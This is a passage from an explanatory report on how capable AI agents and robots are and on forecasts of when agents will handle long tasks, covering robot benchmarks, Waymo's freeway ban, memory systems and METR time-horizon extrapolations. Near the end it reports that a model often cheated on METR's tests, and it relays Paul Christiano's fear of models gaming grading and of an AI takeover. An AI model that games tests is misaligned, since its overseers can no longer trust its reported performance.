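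For the Rubik's cube, an ordinary program worked out the solution and the hand only had to carry it out. The test sequence took 26 quarter turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed it in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors. When the system relied on cameras alone, it got halfway twice but never finished.

If the actions are independent, a 20% chance of completing 43 of them means that each succeeds about 96% of the time (0.2^(1/43) ≈ 0.963). The hand was therefore good at single moves but still usually dropped the cube or got stuck before the end. The 20% figure comes from only ten trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

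Changes in the hardware can also make a learned policy perform worse. When Akkaya and colleagues reran an older policy for the block task, its average fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0, presumably because they had modified the hand and the simulator since.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most mature agents that act physically in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

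Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. But the cars have driven much too far for luck to explain a difference this large, and the figures cover ordinary service, not just successful trips. No household robot has a comparable record in everyday use.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). In a separate case on Highway 280, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets,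 the second halt of the year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not appear in its injury statistics, even though a car among road workers is dangerous. Cars can therefore have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one unusual situation. The DMV noted that Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May. A company can send a correction to every car at once, but the correction helps only if it also works at the next road closure.

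Waymo's cars drive only on approved kinds of road in areas the company has mapped in detail. Before the suspension, they could use freeways in five of 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*. This environment is bounded in location, but not in what can happen inside it. Pedestrians step into the road, police officers direct traffic, and nobody can replay a crash from the start. The cars that failed on Route 101 were inside their operating area, on a stretch of road where the rules had temporarily changed.

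Driverless cars are therefore a strong counterexample to the claim that agents work only in settings like video games. Their success still depends partly on a restricted service area, since Waymo chooses the streets and can withdraw from a whole class of roads overnight. The cars also provide little evidence about long-term goals, because the passenger sets the destination and the task ends when the car arrives.

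### From an instruction to a movement

Most general-purpose robots now run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. It starts from a model already trained on images and text, so it knows what a fridge looks like before it has ever controlled a robot. A smaller network, the *action expert*, then learns from recorded robot movements to produce a sequence of commands:

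(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊₄₉) ~ π(· | images, joint positions, instruction)

Each a is a command for all the robot's joints at one moment. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into a plausible movement. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so one sequence covers a second of movement. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and then switches to a new sequence based on newer images. The model calculates this sequence while the robot is still moving, and its training includes simulated delays of up to 0.24 seconds.

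The images cover only about the last six seconds. For a longer job, a second model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into a series of short ones, such as "open the fridge door".

Ai and colleagues tested the system in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it followed most instructions. Across their experiments, success rates were often above 90% for familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% for new ones. The robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single instruction, so a person had to talk it through the steps. After the researchers trained the planning model on those instructions, the robot did about as well without help. The company ran these tests itself and acknowledges that, with so much training data, it is hard to be sure which tasks were really new.

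### Housework in unfamiliar homes

Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, reports that its robot completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes it had not seen before. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey that cites this result, notes that the company ran the evaluation and counted any attempt that needed a safety intervention as a failure. That rule is strict, but Figure AI also chose the tasks. The survey is more cautious about robots already on sale, such as the 1X NEO. Its manufacturer offers remote supervision by an expert for chores the robot can't do alone, and *MIT Technology Review* found that it still needed a remote operator for most tasks.

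The broadest independent evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, a university-led group. Between September and October 2026, they tested eight AI systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. Operators made up tasks using whatever objects were there and rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The systems had no practice on the specific tasks. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category, such as opening things or handling cloth. Overall, the systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, and 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10.

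Practice made a large difference. In another part of the study, five VLAs each learned from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site on the same kind of robot. The best, an older Physical Intelligence model, completed 93.6% of its attempts with a two-armed robot, on tasks such as using a dustpan and opening a microwave. The two parts used different tasks, so the gap does not measure the effect of practice exactly. On a humanoid robot, no model completed any of five tasks after 100 demonstrations of each. Those tasks included folding a towel and hanging up keys.

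AI systems for robots are improving quickly at simulated housework. The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge scored 26% with partial credit, according to *Foresight* (2026). The 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and tighter time limits, but the second-placed team scored 61.5%. That team's full-completion rate was 41.2% on the official private test, according to its report, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026). *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that another system had a full-completion rate of 45.4% on the public tasks and completed 88 of the 100 at least once.

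The demonstrations in that contest average just under six minutes. On METR's newest tasks, software agents can finish work that takes a person about a week. The two figures measure different things, because a person steering a robot is much slower than one using their own hands, but they suggest how far physical agents are behind software agents.

Results from one home also overstate how well a robot will do in others. In the simulated homes of *HomeLoop* (2026), where a robot works with smart devices, Google's Gemma model completed 60.3% of a set of tasks in the main house and 42.0% of the same tasks in ten other homes. The model also switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested this situation, though it had never done so in the main house.

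### Remembering a household

A household robot also has to remember where things are and what people want, much of which changes when it isn't looking. *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated homes where people talk, move objects and adjust devices over several days.

In one example, Bob's weekend coffee routine is set for 08:30. Two days later he sets the kitchen timer to 04:00 by mistake, and the next morning the robot corrects it to 07:00, his weekday time. Asked what time Bob had set by mistake, Mem0, an existing memory system, answered 08:30 because it had found the routine instead of the error.

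On 310 questions of this kind, four existing memory systems scored between 0.31 and 0.58 out of 1. They often found the right part of the history but missed the event that mattered. One system retrieved a relevant session for 84% of the questions, but only 36% of the specific events needed to answer them.

Zhang and colleagues built ObsMem, a system that keeps a dated history for each object and device and separates what the robot saw from what someone told it. If Bob says the laptop is on the sofa, ObsMem stores this as a report. If the robot sees the laptop there, and people later use the room when the robot can't see them, ObsMem can mark the location as uncertain. ObsMem scored 0.71 on the questions. On 21 planning tasks, in which the robot had to choose its actions using remembered facts, it scored 0.68, and the best of the other systems scored 0.54.

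These scores are probably higher than a real robot would achieve. The simulation gave every object a name and recorded each change correctly, whereas a robot would have to recognise Bob's laptop on camera and tell it apart from his partner's. The results therefore measure only memory, and the systems still made many mistakes.

### Failures of the body and failures of the agent

A robot can fail because it has the wrong plan, as a software agent can, or because it carries out the right plan badly. *Body and Soul* (2026) sorted the failures of a Xiaomi robot model on simulated kitchen tasks. In 24% of them, the robot acted on the wrong object, for example picking up a banana when told to move a chicken drumstick. In another 19%, it skipped or repeated a step, or started one before finishing the last. Agents using office software make similar mistakes. But in 38% of the failures, the robot tried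 the right action on the right object and failed physically, at a task it had managed in other trials. In one case, it put a pitcher in a cabinet, and the pitcher tipped over and fell out.

Adding GPT-6 Astra to the system raised its success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%, so a better language model can correct some of these failures. Language models can also compete with specialised robot models at controlling movement. In 901 of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, an agent built on a general model such as Astra attempted the same task as a VLA. The general agent got further in 394 of these, the VLA got further in 265, and the rest were ties, though neither kind was reliable.

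Long tasks are hard for AI models even when they don't have to control a body. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested only the planning of household work. The best models met 59% of the individual goals but completed 16% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern on OSWorld 2.0.

Having a body makes long tasks harder because each step is more likely to fail. In *PAIR* (2026), household requests needed 9.9 steps on average, so a robot would have to get each step right about 93% of the time to complete half of them. Six versions of vision-language-action models (VLAs) completed none of 120 requests. They succeeded at placing an object only 1.2% of the time, mostly because they had already failed to pick it up or to open a door. Letting the planning model operate appliances by software command instead of physically raised the success rate for those steps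 from 0.4% to about 14%.

Better planning and memory should therefore help both robots and software agents. Only robots have to deal with unreliable grasping, the need to react within a fraction of a second, worn parts and a shortage of movement data, so an agent that just runs the shop's accounts doesn't need to solve these problems.

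## Forecasts and expert judgement

Most published forecasts concern software agents, which do not depend on better robot hardware. Forecasters look at much the same evidence, but their dates range from 2027 to well into the 2030s, partly because they are predicting different milestones. An AI that can do research by itself may not be able to learn on the job as an employee does.

### Reasons to expect a long wait

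Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents, as the industry liked to say. Agents then used computers badly and forgot what users told them, and he expected these problems to take about ten years to fix. He had worked on self-driving software at Tesla, where he saw how far an impressive demonstration is from a dependable product. In his experience, each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

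Part of Karpathy's assessment changed within months. In the interview, he said agents had been little help with his unusual code. In January 2026 he wrote that between November and December he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents. Judging by OSWorld 2.0, agents have also become much better at using computers. Progress on memory is less clear, and his ten-year forecast runs until 2035.

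Patel's own argument in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) centred on continual learning. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play one note, sending them away when they get it wrong, and writing instructions for a new student who has never played. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing receipts, and even odds that one could learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

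Patel's diagnosis has held up fairly well. Notes helped agents a great deal when the agents saw the right answer after every question, but three strong models played *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times without improving. However, *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, two years earlier than he had previously expected an AI that learns like an ordinary employee.

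Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start his own company, thinks language models are the wrong foundation for such agents. An agent that plans has to predict the effects of its actions. LeCun wants it to do this with a *world model*, trained largely on video, that predicts the important features of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. His colleagues at Meta demonstrated a modest version, V-JEPA 2, in 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and could then plan simple pick-and-place movements in places it had not seen.

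In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use a language model as the central part of an AI system. Almost two years later, the leading software agents are all built around one, and many of the newest robots also start from a model trained on text and images, though his deadline is still three years away. His prediction is better supported for physical work, where the systems in RoboColosseum completed 0.4% of attempts at the hardest tasks.

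Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) does not depend on any missing technology. They distinguish inventing a method from building products and from the slow process of adopting them. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

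Anthropic's usage data fit this view, since in January 2026 people were giving agents much smaller jobs than the agents could handle. But capable agents could arrive soon and still affect the economy slowly, so the argument is a weak reason to think that the agents themselves are distant. In his latest comment, made after METR's November update, Kapoor addressed capability, saying he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

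### A zero for long-term memory

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a measurable definition of "artificial general intelligence". *A Definition of AGI* requires an AI to match the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth 10 points each, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists use to organise human intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

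Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The test covers linking previously unrelated things (4 points), remembering the content of a story or conversation (3) and remembering something word for word (3). The model has to show that it still has the information later, when the text is no longer in front of it. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, so the progress made over about two and a half years was almost entirely in other abilities.

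Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and retrieval from an outside store as ways of hiding the gap in memory, so the score of zero is partly a matter of definition. An agent with a folder of notes keeps information between sessions, and it would score above zero on a test that counted the harness as part of the agent. The zero is better evidence for the narrower claim that the models themselves do not retain what they experience.

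### What surveyed researchers expected

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest survey to ask about agent-like tasks. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. In aggregate, they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and could download and fine-tune a language model by itself.

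Agents completed at least the second task, fine-tuning one model, earlier than forecast. Nijkamp and colleagues' agent ran about 40 training experiments in ten days, which is considerably harder.

The longer-range answers are difficult to use. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the questions affected the answers at least as much as the researchers' views of the technology did.

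### Forecasts that were too slow

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

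METR's November figure of about a working week is well above Cotra's January median and well below her March guess. In January, she had thought there was only a 20% chance of exceeding roughly that level. The November figure is rough, so the true one could be closer to either forecast. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research, including coming up with the ideas, by the end of 2026. With under four weeks left in the year, people still choose the research priorities at OpenAI.

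OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its own deadline for building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI both set the intern goal and judged whether it had met it, and its definition does not specify how often the system must complete such tasks.

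### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known short forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors have revised their expectations in both directions. They define an *automated coder* as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and a *superhuman AI researcher* as one that meets the same standard for research staff.

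| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario reaches superintelligence during 2027 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely during 2027 (all the authors) |

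Early results supported the longer dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But coding agents then improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

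At one doubling every four months, that last change alone brings the date forward by more than six months. It was a judgement that no measurement could have settled. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of the method and doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work.

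The November revision relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI assistance alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Under the forecasters' own models, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%.

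Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated in several ways in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and got dates for a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, which would include the long-running jobs that agents now do badly.

The agreement between several methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all project a recent acceleration forward. The Rundown AI points out that METR did not run a controlled experiment, and that Anthropic cut much of what METR had considered its most useful evidence before publication. The earliest date comes from filtering a model that had given the new observation a very low probability, so that model may be wrong in other ways. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027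 is somewhat less likely than not.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is even more worried. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he told an audience in Toronto he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Mowshowitz, he said on Patel's podcast that a takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

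METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tests, which is good evidence of gaming. A takeover would also require agents to pursue an aim of their own over a long period, and Anthropic found no such aims in its four hacking cases. But Christiano's warning is about where rapid progress could lead, so evidence from today's agents can't confirm or refute it.

### From a week of work to a month

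Anyone can make a forecast of this kind from METR's trend. If the time horizon is now H₀ and doubles every D months, the wait until it reaches H is

wait = D × log₂(H / H₀)

In its November update, METR put the time horizon of the best models at about a working week, or 40 hours, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the time horizon would reach a month of work, or 160 hours, after two more doublings. That would take 7.2 months, until late June 2027.

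The starting time horizon has little effect on the forecast. METR (2026) put the usual error in a time horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. A factor-of-two error adds or removes one doubling. The pace of progress matters more over longer periods. METR has measured a doubling time of 196 days over 2019–2025, but 89 days since 2024. If progress slowed to the 196-day pace, agents would reach the month-long task in December 2027.

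Requiring 99% success changes the answer much more. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. On METR's logistic curve, the 99% horizon implied by those figures is about 1/280 of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, which has a flatter curve, the ratio is about 1/2,250.

| Assumption | Doublings | Month-long task arrives |
|---|---|---|
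| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 2 | June 2027 |
| 50% success, doubling every 196 days | 2 | December 2027 |
| 99% success, GPT-5's curve, 3.6 months | 10.1 | December 2029 |
| 99% success, Opus 4.6's curve, 3.6 months | 13.1 | Autumn 2030 |
| 99% success, Opus 4.6's curve, 196 days | 13.1 | December 2033 |

The last date is only two years before the end of Karpathy's decade, so someone can accept METR's trend and still expect a long wait if they require high reliability. The formula also reproduces his point about nines. At today's pace, each additional nine of reliability takes roughly 15 months on GPT-5's curve and 20 on Opus 4.6's.

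The lower rows extrapolate the formula far beyond its data. With GPT-5's curve, 99% success on a month-long task implies a 50% horizon of about 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work, and METR has never measured a 99% horizon. It is also unclear what a task of that length would be. Cotra points out that several programmers can easily divide a month-long project but cannot usefully divide the debugging of one failing test. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that consistently handle 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size by splitting them up and keeping good records.

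Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers who never see the whole might take two months. Reliability would also still matter, because someone has to find the pieces that went wrong.

### Figures from inside the companies

All these dates assume that real work resembles METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it does not. Naam compared horizons derived from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of agents. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the factor of 33 also applied at 50% success, and horizons on real work grew at the same pace as those on benchmarks, agents would reach month-long tasks five doublings later, around the start of 2029 instead of June 2027.

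OpenAI's figures allow a more direct estimate. The Rundown AI gives the share of delegated research tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles every five months and would reach a month of work in about May 2029. The same rough fit gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and only 16 minutes in October. Agents completed long tasks much more often, but they were hardly more reliable on short ones. This agrees with Naam, who puts the company's 80% horizon at about 12 minutes and finds that it grew far more slowly than forecasts predicted.

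Two data points are weak evidence for a date three years away, and the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which jobs to delegate, which would overstate the trend. On the other hand, some delegated tasks may have been impossible, and Naam acknowledges that Anthropic's agents could be well ahead. METR and OpenAI also measure hours differently, because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Part of the factor of 33 therefore comes from the difference between the human workers.

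Success also varies with the type of work within a single company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. An average horizon can't predict when agents will be able to do either job, and a shopkeeper's work is even less like METR's tasks than these two jobs are.
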